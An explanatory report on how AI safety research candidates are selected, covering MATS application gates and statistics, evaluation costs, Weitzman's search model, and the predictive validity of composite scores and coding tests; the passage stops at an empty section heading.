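# How AI safety research candidates are assessed, and why strong ones are missed

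## Who hires AI safety researchers and how a selection round works

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers never intended. Much of it is experimental work in which researchers test models, examine their internal workings, or try training them differently. The field also includes mathematical theory, security work and the study of government policy. It is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. Employers reject nearly everyone who applies, yet many say they cannot find the researchers they need.

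### Employers and roles

The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) have some of the largest safety teams, but these teams are a small share of their staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Roughly 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

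Headcounts in this field are rough. The 2025 estimate gave OpenAI 15 people in technical safety and 10 in governance. That estimate and Olson's column probably define "safety" differently, since OpenAI is unlikely to have grown its safety staff eightfold in the six months before the column. The 2025 list also counts the nonprofit Apart Research twice, while readers objected that it leaves out academics who do safety work without using the label. Those readers expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which would make the estimate's total of 1,100 too low.

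Governments also hire safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models. It also lists nonprofits such as METR (31 people), which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research (10 people), which works on keeping control of models that may not be trustworthy. The list includes some startups as well, and various university groups that mostly have ten people or fewer.

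Roughly, a research scientist chooses questions and designs experiments, and a research engineer builds the software and runs the experiments, but the roles overlap. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe a single role on their Google DeepMind safety team, "member of technical staff", whose holders lean towards research or engineering, and they expect researchers to be fairly skilled engineers too. In late 2025 MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that frontier companies also separate research staff, who try out new safety ideas, from implementation staff, who build those ideas into products without making the products worse at other things. This division may matter more to outsiders, because companies fill implementation posts largely from among their own engineers, which leaves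 outsiders competing mostly for research posts.

Many people enter the field through fellowships, which are fixed-term, mentored research programmes that train people and let employers observe them. MATS runs one with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and elsewhere; its summer 2027 cohort will last twelve weeks. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The four-month Anthropic Fellows Program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts went on to full-time safety work at Anthropic. A fellowship round is therefore often, in effect, the first stage of hiring.

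### A round from form to offer

MATS publishes its selection process in some detail. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it closed the first application form on 6 September 2026 and scheduled offers for early to mid-November, a round of about ten weeks.

Applicants first chose one or more of seven tracks, among them Empirical (experiments on models), Theory and Biosecurity. They described their background, wrote two long answers of about 200 to 600 words each, answered a few extra questions if their track had them, and named two referees. The application also included a 20-minute reasoning test with numerical, probabilistic and spatial problems. MATS advises people to set aside a few hours, and more if they apply to several tracks.

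In the central evaluation that followed, applicants on the Empirical track took one or two standardised assessments covering technical implementation and research taste (skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth doing). The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. Applicants on the other tracks skipped this step. Everyone still in the round then applied to particular streams (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) and answered the mentors' questions. Some streams asked for a longer research proposal.

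From October, mentors read the applications to their own streams. They often add interviews or a work test, a task of several hours that resembles the job. MATS contacts referees only for selected candidates who have got past the first form. Finally, mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching process turns both sets of rankings into offers.

A gate is any stage that removes applicants before anyone looks at them more closely, and some gates let through a much smaller share than others. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts for the summer 2026 round, which had a similar shape. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first gate, where a language model screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum bar. MATS then scored the written materials, again with a language model, and passed only 804 people on to the mentors. The mentors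 invited 519 to a work test or an interview and ranked 189. The programme made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Together, the first two gates removed 1,399 people, nearly two thirds of all applicants, before any mentor saw their application.

The odds also depended on the track. On the Empirical track 107 of 1,683 applicants got an offer, about 6%. For Compute Infrastructure it was 6 of 277, about 2%. (People could choose several tracks, so the same person may appear in both figures.)

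Company rounds follow much the same order, with less writing and more conversation. At Google DeepMind, the safety team starts with the CV and a two-paragraph note on why the applicant would fit and why they want the job, followed by a short screening interview. Farquhar and Shah then give fairly few candidates about four longer interviews, and invite very few to meet particular teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. They allow coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, in every engineering interview, and they expect most candidates who choose not to use them to fail.

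Organizations can check references at quite different stages of selection. In January 2026, Anthropic described a fellowship process that put the reference check alongside the initial application, before the technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. An applicant whose referees have no influence with the selectors could therefore be at a disadvantage from the start of one selection round, but reach the middle of another before references mattered.

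Timing can also keep candidates out. According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), most programmes run on annual or semi-annual cycles with short application windows, so someone who misses a deadline may wait half a year or more for the next one.

### Right and wrong decisions

A signal is anything an evaluator can observe about a candidate and use to estimate ability, such as a paper, a test score or a reference. Its validity is how strongly it correlates with later performance, from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). The selection ratio is the share of applicants who are accepted, which was 5.7% in the summer 2026 MATS round. Each decision in a round has one of four outcomes.

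| | Would do the work well | Would do the work badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | correct acceptance | false positive |
| **Rejected** | false negative | correct rejection |

Employers find out when they have hired a weak candidate because they see that person's work. Strong candidates they reject go elsewhere, so the employer's records mostly don't show the mistake. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again and routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times. Some of them will have improved between attempts, but others were presumably good enough the first time, which suggests that selection rounds miss some strong candidates.

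The two errors are also tied together by arithmetic. Suppose that 300 of the 2,203 summer applicants would have done the work well (nobody knows the real number). With 126 offers, an evaluator who never made a mistake would still reject 174 of them. An evaluator who gave 26 of the offers to the wrong people would reject 200. In general, if everyone accepts their offer:

false negatives = able applicants − offers + false positives

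Better judgement therefore removes errors in pairs, since each bad acceptance avoided frees a place for an able applicant. But if able applicants outnumber offers, the excess will be rejected however good the judgement is, and only more offers can reduce that number of false negatives. The 63 people on the waiting list suggest that able applicants did outnumber offers, because at least one stream had thought each of them worth ranking.

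### Crowded rounds and open posts

Applicant numbers have risen, though not steadily. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh, 1,454 for the eighth, 1,296 for the ninth and 2,210 (including seven duplicates) for the tenth, in summer 2026. The programme had places for about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. The summer 2026 round drew twice as many applicants as the 2025 estimate of the whole field's size, which includes policy staff and advocates.

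Ordinary vacancies also attract many applicants. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Yet posts in the field stay open for months, which seems odd, because if even a few percent of several hundred applicants are good, someone should get the job fairly quickly.

MATS concluded from its 23 interviews that a shortage of supervisors leads organisations to hold out for people who can set a research agenda and work with little guidance from the start. A senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality drops, and extra funding does not quickly produce more senior researchers. An organisation with no supervision to spare cannot train anyone, and a hiring mistake takes up time it does not have. It therefore also relies on the evidence it trusts most, a calibrated reference from someone who has worked with the candidate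 and whose standards the employer knows.

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, asked more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications what they need (*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*). The managers mainly struggle to find people who can own and lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. They don't consider years in the field essential, since few people have them, and would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere.

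If this is right, the field has plenty of talented juniors, and the open posts are mostly for people who would supervise them. A rejected junior may be a good researcher whom nobody had time to train, and better tests or interviews would not have got that person in. This explains some of the false negatives, but employers may still misjudge the remaining applicants. The worst case in the arithmetic above is a post that stays open while able people apply for it, because the employer has added a false negative and still has nobody doing the work.

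These interviews have several limitations. MATS chose which organisations to include, conducted fewer interviews on the governance side, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. Hiring managers described their own reasons for being selective, which is weaker evidence than a record of whom they rejected and why. MATS and BlueDot also both train newcomers, so they have a stake in what employers are thought to want. Still, employers in both sets of interviews said they need people who require little supervision, which is not an especially convenient finding for a programme whose participants need mentors.

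Besides supervision, headcount limits and pay constrain hiring. Some of the larger organisations that MATS interviewed had room to take on more people but could not because of internal headcount limits. The employers BlueDot spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of big technology companies, which may deter a senior engineer with a family and a mortgage from applying.

AI seems to be making the shortage worse. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste and strategic judgement to rise.

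Anthropic has since started recruiting for that kind of judgement outside the field. Its Residency, which took applications until 22 November 2026, offers professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers six weeks to six months of paid research. It pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and requires no background in machine learning. This addresses the shortage fairly directly, if enough residents stay. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year to expand capacity. That will give more people a first chance, but they will then look for jobs under the same few supervisors until some of them are senior enough to supervise others.

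## What it costs to evaluate a candidate

Evaluating a candidate takes staff time, including some hours that senior researchers would otherwise spend on research. It also takes the candidate's time, most of it unpaid, and leaves the post empty for weeks or months. The people who design a selection round bear only some of these burdens, so counting them separately is useful.

### Reviewers' hours

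In a round of 2,200 applicants, about the size of the summer 2026 MATS round, spending five minutes on each application takes about 183 hours, or four and a half weeks of one person's work. Spending three hours on each takes 6,600 hours, more than three working years. Three hours is at the low end of what a finalist for a research job typically gets, which is between three and ten hours of interviews. But with 126 offers to make, three hours for every applicant comes to about 52 hours of evaluation per offer.

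Accounts from 2026 put the time for a first reading at anywhere from 30 seconds per CV to about five minutes per candidate. At 30 seconds each, one person can read 2,200 CVs in about 18 hours. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, warns that reviewers with so little time for each application may make worse choices.

Averages like these probably understate the attention that serious applicants get. In a discussion of a position that drew more than 1,200 applications, one participant guessed that over 800 were junk. If a reviewer can discard two thirds of the applications within seconds, they can spend fifteen minutes on each of the rest and still average about five minutes per application.

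Gates save time in the same way. If reviewers spent five minutes on every summer applicant and three hours only on the 519 whom MATS mentors advanced to a work test or an interview, the total would be about 1,740 hours, roughly a quarter of what three hours for everyone would take. But nearly 1,700 people would get only five minutes.

The cost depends on who reads the applications. Anthropic's residency for experienced outsiders pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or roughly $175 to $250 an hour. At those rates, spending five minutes on each application costs $32,000 to $46,000 in total, and spending three hours on each costs $1.2 million to $1.7 million. Recruiters cost much less, and language models, which did the first scoring for MATS, cost even less than recruiters.

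### Senior researchers' hours

A recruiter can check that a form is complete, but it takes a researcher to judge whether a proposed experiment is any good. Researchers' time for supervision is already the field's main shortage, according to MATS's interviews with employers. Reading applications leaves them less time to mentor, however much they are paid.

Until 2026 each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. The summer 2026 round was the first with a centralised review, which moved much of the reading away from mentors. If about 100 mentors had split up all the applicants and spent three hours on each, the work would have taken each mentor 66 hours, more than eight working days. Doing the same for only the 519 would have taken each mentor about 16 hours. MATS used its composite score to "compress the pool to a stream-reviewable size", so how many applicants passed depended partly on how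 much the mentors could read, and some who didn't pass may have been perfectly good.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

The best published account of what a very thorough evaluation costs is several years old and concerns a different kind of researcher. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began hiring generalist research analysts to evaluate its past grants and the reasoning behind its priorities. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Muehlhauser (2019) described a CV screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month trial in person. The process produced five hires and was, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, a full-year effort.

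The organisation invited seventeen people to the trial, and twelve took part. It hired four of them, plus a fifth person who skipped the trial because of outstanding work tests. Muehlhauser doesn't count staff hours, but we can estimate the trial's cost in salary. Twelve people for three months is 36 months of pay, or nine months for each of the four hires. Trialists who received no offer also got three months' severance. If all eight of the others received it, that adds 24 months and brings the total to 15 months of pay per hire, not counting housing, moving costs or staff time for supervision and grading.

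In most cases the hiring team did not have a good idea of who would fit until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could get one in much less than four to six weeks. This was partly because the organisation had done little of this work before, so it had no finished examples to show people and no settled standard for grading them. A team hiring for a well-understood engineering job should learn faster, but one hiring someone to start a new line of safety research may well face the same problem.

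Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, which Muehlhauser took as a sign that the demanding process drove away fewer good people than the team had feared. That figure excludes anyone who read the description and never applied. Trialists found the programme more stressful than the organisers had realised, and Open Philanthropy decided not to run another on that scale any time soon.

### What applicants pay

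Two rejected applicants recorded how long they spent on the same round. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, written under a pseudonym in 2019, reports 22 hours of work before a rejection at the work-test stage. The other applicant spent 16 hours and was rejected at the same stage. Open Philanthropy offered to pay applicants for the time they spent on its tests, which was unusual.

The pseudonymous applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Over twelve months, the applicant sought 20 positions connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has funded and staffed much of AI safety. The applications took about 300 itemised hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and led to no offers. One research scholarship application took 50 hours, and two work trials took 32 hours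 each. Only four of the 20 processes paid anything. Few of the positions were in AI research, so the list is better evidence of how long such processes take than of a machine learning engineer's odds.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is an applicant's account of spending 35 to 40 hours applying to the autumn 2026 cohort of MATS, an AI safety research programme, and getting a place with OpenAI's safety team. The first form took two hours and the tests took four. Answering 14 questions for nine streams took 20 to 25 hours, and preparing for one 25-minute interview took another ten hours. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant, who regretted applying to so many and thought 24 hours would be typical for a similar applicant.

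Those figures allow a rough estimate for a whole round. If each of the 2,203 summer applicants spent two hours on the form, each of the 804 who reached the mentors spent another 16 hours on tests and essays, and each of the 519 interview candidates spent six hours preparing, the total is about 20,000 hours, or some 160 hours per offer. This rests on one successful applicant's guess about a later and somewhat different round, and many people probably finished the form in half an hour. Still, the total is about three times the 6,600 hours of evaluators' time that looked prohibitive.

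Employers have little reason to limit the essays they ask for, because they only spend time reading them, while applicants have to write them. Employers also tend to underestimate how long applications take. MATS suggested 45 to 90 minutes for a strong answer, but the successful applicant needed about two hours. Other candidates were told that forms would take half an hour, then found several essay questions in them. *On failing to get EA jobs*, written by an applicant in 2024, recommends asking for little at first and more at each later stage, since a first questionnaire that takes hours wastes the time of the 90% who go no further. MATS roughly follows this pattern, with most of the hours coming after the first selection stage.

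### Delay

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS took applications until 18 January and announced decisions between mid-March and early April, eight to eleven weeks later. Some employers take much longer. One senior professional trying to move into AI safety went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team. These included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. The candidate would have expected less for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer was unfamiliar with their earlier submission.

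Much of the delay probably comes from waiting for busy people to grade candidates' work. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has a post for someone to keep hiring rounds moving. The duties listed in *Hiring Associate* include sending a work test to fifty candidates and chasing the internal reviewers "whose grading a round depends on". A coordinator can shorten the wait between stages, but the reviewers still have to make time for grading.

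A slow round also favours people with enough savings to keep a summer free until April. Applicants with a family to support, or with another offer that expires in February, may have to drop out, and the employer never learns how good they were. Applicants can also be rushed once they are accepted. The successful MATS applicant had a few days to decide, then had to leave a master's programme and cancel housing in another city.

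### When a candidate is worth examining

Evaluating candidates takes time and money, so an employer has to decide whom to evaluate next and when to stop. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved an idealised version of this problem. A searcher called Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. For each box, she knows the probabilities of the possible rewards and the price of opening it. She can open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, but she keeps only the best reward she has found. In hiring, the boxes are applicants, the reward is the value of their work, and opening a box means evaluating an applicant.

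For each box Pandora works out a number z, the reservation price. If X is the unknown reward and c the cost of opening, and if delay is ignored, z is the solution of

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average gain from opening the box when Pandora already holds something worth z. Only results above z count, because otherwise she keeps what she has. So z is the value in hand at which the average gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. She should open the closed box with the highest z, and stop once her best find is worth more than the z of every box still closed. Weitzman proved that no other strategy does better on average. Each box's z depends only on that box, so she can rank the boxes without working through every possible sequence.

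If X follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cost is in the same units, the equation becomes c = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)), where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

| Applicant | Expected value | Standard deviation | Cost of examining | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

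If the employer already has a candidate worth 0.5, examining A or B would improve on that by about 0.20 on average. That gain justifies the time needed to examine A but not B, who takes three times as long to judge. The employer should therefore examine A and ignore B, although the two are equally promising and no prejudice is involved. B might be someone who works in an unfamiliar field or has no referee the employer knows.

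Applicant C costs as much to evaluate as B, but the employer is much less sure about C, so C should be evaluated first. Uncertainty raises z because Pandora can always walk away from a bad result, so only the chance of a very good one matters. In Weitzman's own example, alpha is a technology that costs less to develop than omega, takes less time and has a higher expected return. Omega has a one-in-five chance of a very large return and otherwise yields nothing, yet developing it first is slightly better (56.3 against 55.9). Uncertainty about an applicant is therefore a reason to check their CV sooner, even though the cost of checking is a reason to leave it until later. A reviewer who sets aside a strange CV because it is hard to interpret may be doing the opposite of what Pandora would do.

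Consider a simpler case in which all good candidates are equally valuable, all others are worth nothing, and the employer needs only one. The employer should then rank applicants for assessment by their probability of being good divided by the time it takes to assess them. An applicant who takes three hours to assess must be three times as likely to be good as one who takes one hour to get the same place in the queue.

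Weitzman's full equation also discounts rewards that arrive later, so a longer examination lowers z, just as a more expensive one does.

Hiring differs from the model in several ways, many of which Weitzman listed as limitations. Pandora opens one box at a time and learns nothing from it about the others. Employers assess several candidates at once, and they learn from one physicist what to expect of the next. They can also assess a candidate in stages and stop partway. Some candidates take other jobs before the search ends. The model also lets Pandora keep only one reward, whereas a fellowship fills 126 places.

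For overworked evaluators, the model's most important omission may be a limit on how many boxes Pandora can open. Under such a limit, her rule no longer shows which boxes to open, and if she can open only one, she should choose alpha, the safe option. Weitzman expected a binding time limit to make the best policy less risky in general. An employer with two free afternoons therefore has a decent reason to prefer familiar candidates, but would lose that reason with more time.

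Opening a box also reveals exactly what is in it, while Open Philanthropy's trial took two months to give only a good indication. When evaluation is imperfect, the chance that a candidate is bad matters again, because the employer may hire that candidate by mistake. The cost c includes only what Pandora pays. If she also had to pay for applicants' hours, she would open fewer boxes or find a cheaper way to open them.

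In Weitzman's model, Pandora must open a box before she can take it, but employers can hire somebody without a trial, as Open Philanthropy did once in 2018. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) allows for this and finds that both the order of inspection and the rule for when to stop can change. Skipping a trial saves time and money, but the hire may turn out worse than expected. A reference from a trusted colleague makes that less likely, which helps explain why an employer short of time would rely on one.

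Whether a long search is worth its cost also depends on how much better the best candidate is than the next. Ball (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, argued after about 25 applications that many roles didn't justify months of searching when decent people were already known. A reply cited a survey from the previous year in which leaders in effective altruism valued the gap between their first and second choices at a median of $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball assumed that a full hiring round costs 20k. If that is in dollars, the round pays for itself when it raises the chance of getting the first choice instead of the second by 40 percentage points for a junior post, or about 9 for a senior one.

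Ball distrusted the survey, which by her count had seven respondents. Others in the discussion suspected that people overrate the colleague they hired, and doubted that repeating the round would pick the same winner. But the survey may also understate the value of a search, because it compares two finalists, and an employer who skipped the search might have hired its tenth choice. The case for a long search looks fairly good for senior posts and doubtful for many junior ones.

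### Is judging the bottleneck?

In March 2019 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum made the broader claim that effective altruism was "vetting-constrained". The movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of able people looking for work, and the writer estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations were ready to put the two together. Grantmakers still funded mostly established groups. The writer thought this was partly because the new ones weren't good enough and partly because nobody had time to find out whether they were, since an overloaded grantmaker's safest choice is to do nothing or to back a group it knows.

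The evidence was anecdotal. One new organisation was interviewed by a grantmaker, who then said they lacked the expertise to evaluate its project and relied on references instead. Another approached at least four funders. Three deferred to a fourth, which repeatedly postponed its decision and at one point admitted it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly.

Grantmakers partly disagreed. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which funded movement-building projects, said that its first open round had drawn fewer applications than expected and that the team could have spent more time on vetting. The fund supported about a quarter of the applicants, about half clearly fell short, and the rest were borderline. Investigating the borderline cases further mostly confirmed the manager's first impression. The manager concluded that the fund was short of mentoring and active outreach,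 and said a year later that it still received only about 12 applications per cycle.

This comes close to testing the claim. If vetting were the constraint, extra hours on borderline cases should have turned up some good projects, and they didn't. But this was one small fund, and the same person formed the first impressions and checked them.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought the claim was roughly right. The easy grants had already been made, and each further one took more effort, which might mean checking a confusing case, advising an inexperienced team, persuading it to change its plans, or finding it in the first place. The grantmaker wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors, and suspected that lowering the bar would do harm, but couldn't say exactly why. Asked how to get more of them, the grantmaker guessed that the obstacles were management capacity, trust, mentorship and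 the vetting of grantmakers. Vetting new grantmakers takes time from people who are already trusted.

Judging candidates and mentoring them are hard to separate here because both take the same people's time. The 2018 recruiting round had trouble with both. Muehlhauser reported that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims, but that the organisation's ability to "assess and deploy" them was weak. Better tests would have helped it assess them, but deploying them required clearer roles and training materials that might take years to write.

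Grantmakers were still in short supply in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* announced that Coefficient Giving had extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied. Hazell had written an earlier version of that post, and when a reader asked why the roles were hard to fill, he answered that Coefficient Giving had little trouble getting bright young people to apply, but that people with perhaps six or more years of work experience who could manage others and set a strategy were scarcer.

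The number of trusted evaluators can grow, though. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. Hazell's job there was his first full-time job in AI safety, after graduate school.

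## What tests, interviews and references predict

Few employers in AI safety have published checks of whether their assessments predict how well candidates will work. MATS can check this because it scores thousands of applicants and its mentors later rate the people who get in. A website dated May 2026 combines those records for five cohorts and is the most detailed public evidence on how well selection in the field works.

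### Where the MATS figures come from

The site has 31 short analyses and names no author, but it almost certainly comes from inside MATS. It uses applications, referees' details and mentors' ratings, which outsiders would not have, and it recommends changes for the autumn 2026 round. One analysis credits someone called Sanyu with re-running old applications through new software, and the MATS staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes the manager who runs the application process. The summer cohort's size also matches the figures in MATS's *Summer 2026*.

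The working notes mention an instruction file of the kind used with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so a coding agent probably did some of the analysis. The prose sometimes disagrees with the tables, and the tables are the better guide when it does. According to one analysis, mentors ranked 60 to 70% of the top tenth of applicants by score. That can't be right, because they ranked only 29% of the top fifth, and 60% of the top tenth would already be 30% of the top fifth. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* says ranked applicants scored visibly higher on a policy writing test, but ranked and unranked applicants both averaged 3.2.

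### The composite score

In the summer 2026 round, a composite score largely decided which applicants reached the mentors. For the Empirical track, the score was

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant. The composite is scored from 0 to 4. If each part is too, an applicant from a distant field with full marks for research skills would lose 0.8 points from the composite, which is a lot given that the Empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged about 2.5.

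MATS measured the score's accuracy by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, with ties counting as half. Scoring applicants at random would give an AUC of about 0.5, and scoring every ranked applicant above every unranked one would give 1. The curve plots the share of ranked applicants that each possible cut-off lets through against the share of unranked ones.

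MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC for the composite of 0.82 across all 1,683 Empirical applicants and 0.68 across the 791 who reached the mentors. The first figure overstates how well the composite matched mentors' judgments, because mentors mostly couldn't rank applicants whom the composite had already removed. The second is a fairer test and shows moderate agreement.

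The exact weights hardly matter. MATS had chosen them by judgement, and its *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with two alternatives on 480 applicants. The original weights and equal weights for all five parts both reached an AUC of 0.67. Weights fitted to the mentors' choices reached 0.71, but some of that gain probably comes from fitting and testing on the same people. The fitted version more than tripled the weight on mathematics and gave machine learning engineering none, which is surprising for a track about experiments on models. Mentors also want different things, so a single score for everyone has to be a compromise. Those in interpretability streams, which study the inner workings of models, put a lot of weight on mathematics, while those in control and oversight streams cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

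Other signals improve the prediction a little. In the test of research taste, applicants assessed a hypothetical line of research involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of the people whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite's among the same 393 people, and the two scores were almost unrelated. Using both raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, though the margin of error just includes no improvement. The test was easy to cheat on. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well on average as the top group, though mentors ranked only three of them.

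MATS also asked applicants to rank a list of AI risks and scored their answers against a reference order. Mentors ranked 15% of the fifth of applicants who were closest to that order and 4% of the fifth who were furthest from it. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of earlier AI safety involvement an applicant listed barely predicted whether mentors ranked them, with an AUC of 0.53. Weak signals predict more when combined. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five signals, including the composite, put an applicant in the upper half. Mentors ranked 9% of applicants with none and 67% of the 24 with all five.

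The evidence so far is only about which candidates mentors picked. If mentors are too impressed by a polished application, a score that rewards polish will have a high AUC without measuring research ability.

One independent measure is a five-hour take-home research engineering test, given to applicants to a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI ran together. Eighty-seven people completed it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.05 between the composite and their test results, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26. A rank correlation compares the order of people on two measures and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was −0.17 for the mathematics score and 0.15 for the software engineering score, neither of which differs reliably from zero.

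The stream seems to have relied heavily on its test. The six people who got offers averaged 32 points, and the 80 it rejected after the test averaged 22. Of those 80, 29% were ranked by at least one stream, presumably a different one in most cases. Employers can evidently disagree a good deal about whether an applicant is worth having.

### The coding test

Applicants to MATS's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts all took the same programming test from CodeSignal, an assessment company. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they were admitted and, for those who were, with their mentors' ratings.

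| Cohort | AUC for admission | ρ with mentors' ratings | Fellows in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

People who did well on the test were more likely to get in, probably because reviewers, who could see the scores, used them. But among those who got in, higher scores did not correlate with higher ratings. MATS calls these results a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

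The second half could mean that the test doesn't predict how well people do research, or that it does and MATS can't see it because the people who did badly on the test never became fellows.

### Range restriction

Range restriction weakens a correlation when researchers measure it only among people already selected. Height is a great advantage in basketball, for example, but taller professionals aren't reliably better players, because nearly everyone short has already dropped out. The same thing happens to any signal that an employer selects on.

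Suppose test scores correlate 0.30 with later performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 10% on the test. Everyone admitted has a high score, and the standard deviation of their scores is only 0.41 of what it was in the whole pool. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is that ratio, the correlation among those admitted is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.30 and u = 0.41, this comes to about 0.13. Admitting the top half instead would leave 0.19.

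Seventy people are too few to distinguish the coding test's correlation of 0.13 from zero, so a single cohort could not have shown that the test works, even if it does. The 95% interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.35. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, MATS would need roughly 460 rated fellows, or six to seven cohorts.

The three cohorts together are more informative, with a combined correlation of about −0.09 and a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05, which excludes 0.13. But MATS didn't admit people on the test alone. Applicants with mediocre coding scores needed another strength to get in, perhaps a good publication or a thoughtful essay, and that strength probably helped them during the programme too. The low scorers who became fellows were therefore stronger than low scorers in general. This pushes the correlation down further and can make it negative even if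 the test is useful.

The detailed ratings fit this explanation. In the eighth cohort, coding scores correlated −0.33 with mentors' ratings of both fellows' knowledge of AI safety and how far they shared the programme's mission. We would expect this if some people got in for their programming and others for their commitment to safety. The pattern was much weaker in the ninth cohort, where the correlations were +0.05 for knowledge and −0.14 for sharing the mission.

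A rough model shows how large the effect could be. It assumes that the coding test is unrelated to all the other evidence, and that the other evidence correlates 0.50 with later performance. The fellows are the top 10% of applicants on a total score that combines the two and correlates 0.50 with the test. The test's AUC for admission is then about 0.77, close to the real figure for the ninth cohort. If the test's true validity is 0.30, its correlation with performance among the fellows would be about 0.08, slightly outside the interval. If its true validity is 0.20, the correlation would be about −0.03, well inside the interval.

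A coding test with a modest validity therefore fits the MATS results, and a very good one doesn't fit easily. Even a modest test may be useful at the gate, where some applicants can barely program, and it costs reviewers almost nothing. It is much harder to justify using it to choose between people who all program well. (Of 14 applicants whom MATS advanced because of strong coding scores, mentors ranked five.)

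MATS still uses coding tests but has changed them. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes one from the autumn 2026 round, about judging the output of language models. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, which seemed to be near the bottom, and still got in. Nobody yet knows whether the new tests predict any better than the old one did.

The external take-home test has the same problem. The 87 people who took it had already passed several stages, so their composites were all fairly high. The correlation of 0.05 therefore probably understates, by an unknown amount, how predictive the composite would be among all 2,203 applicants.

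### How much an application explains

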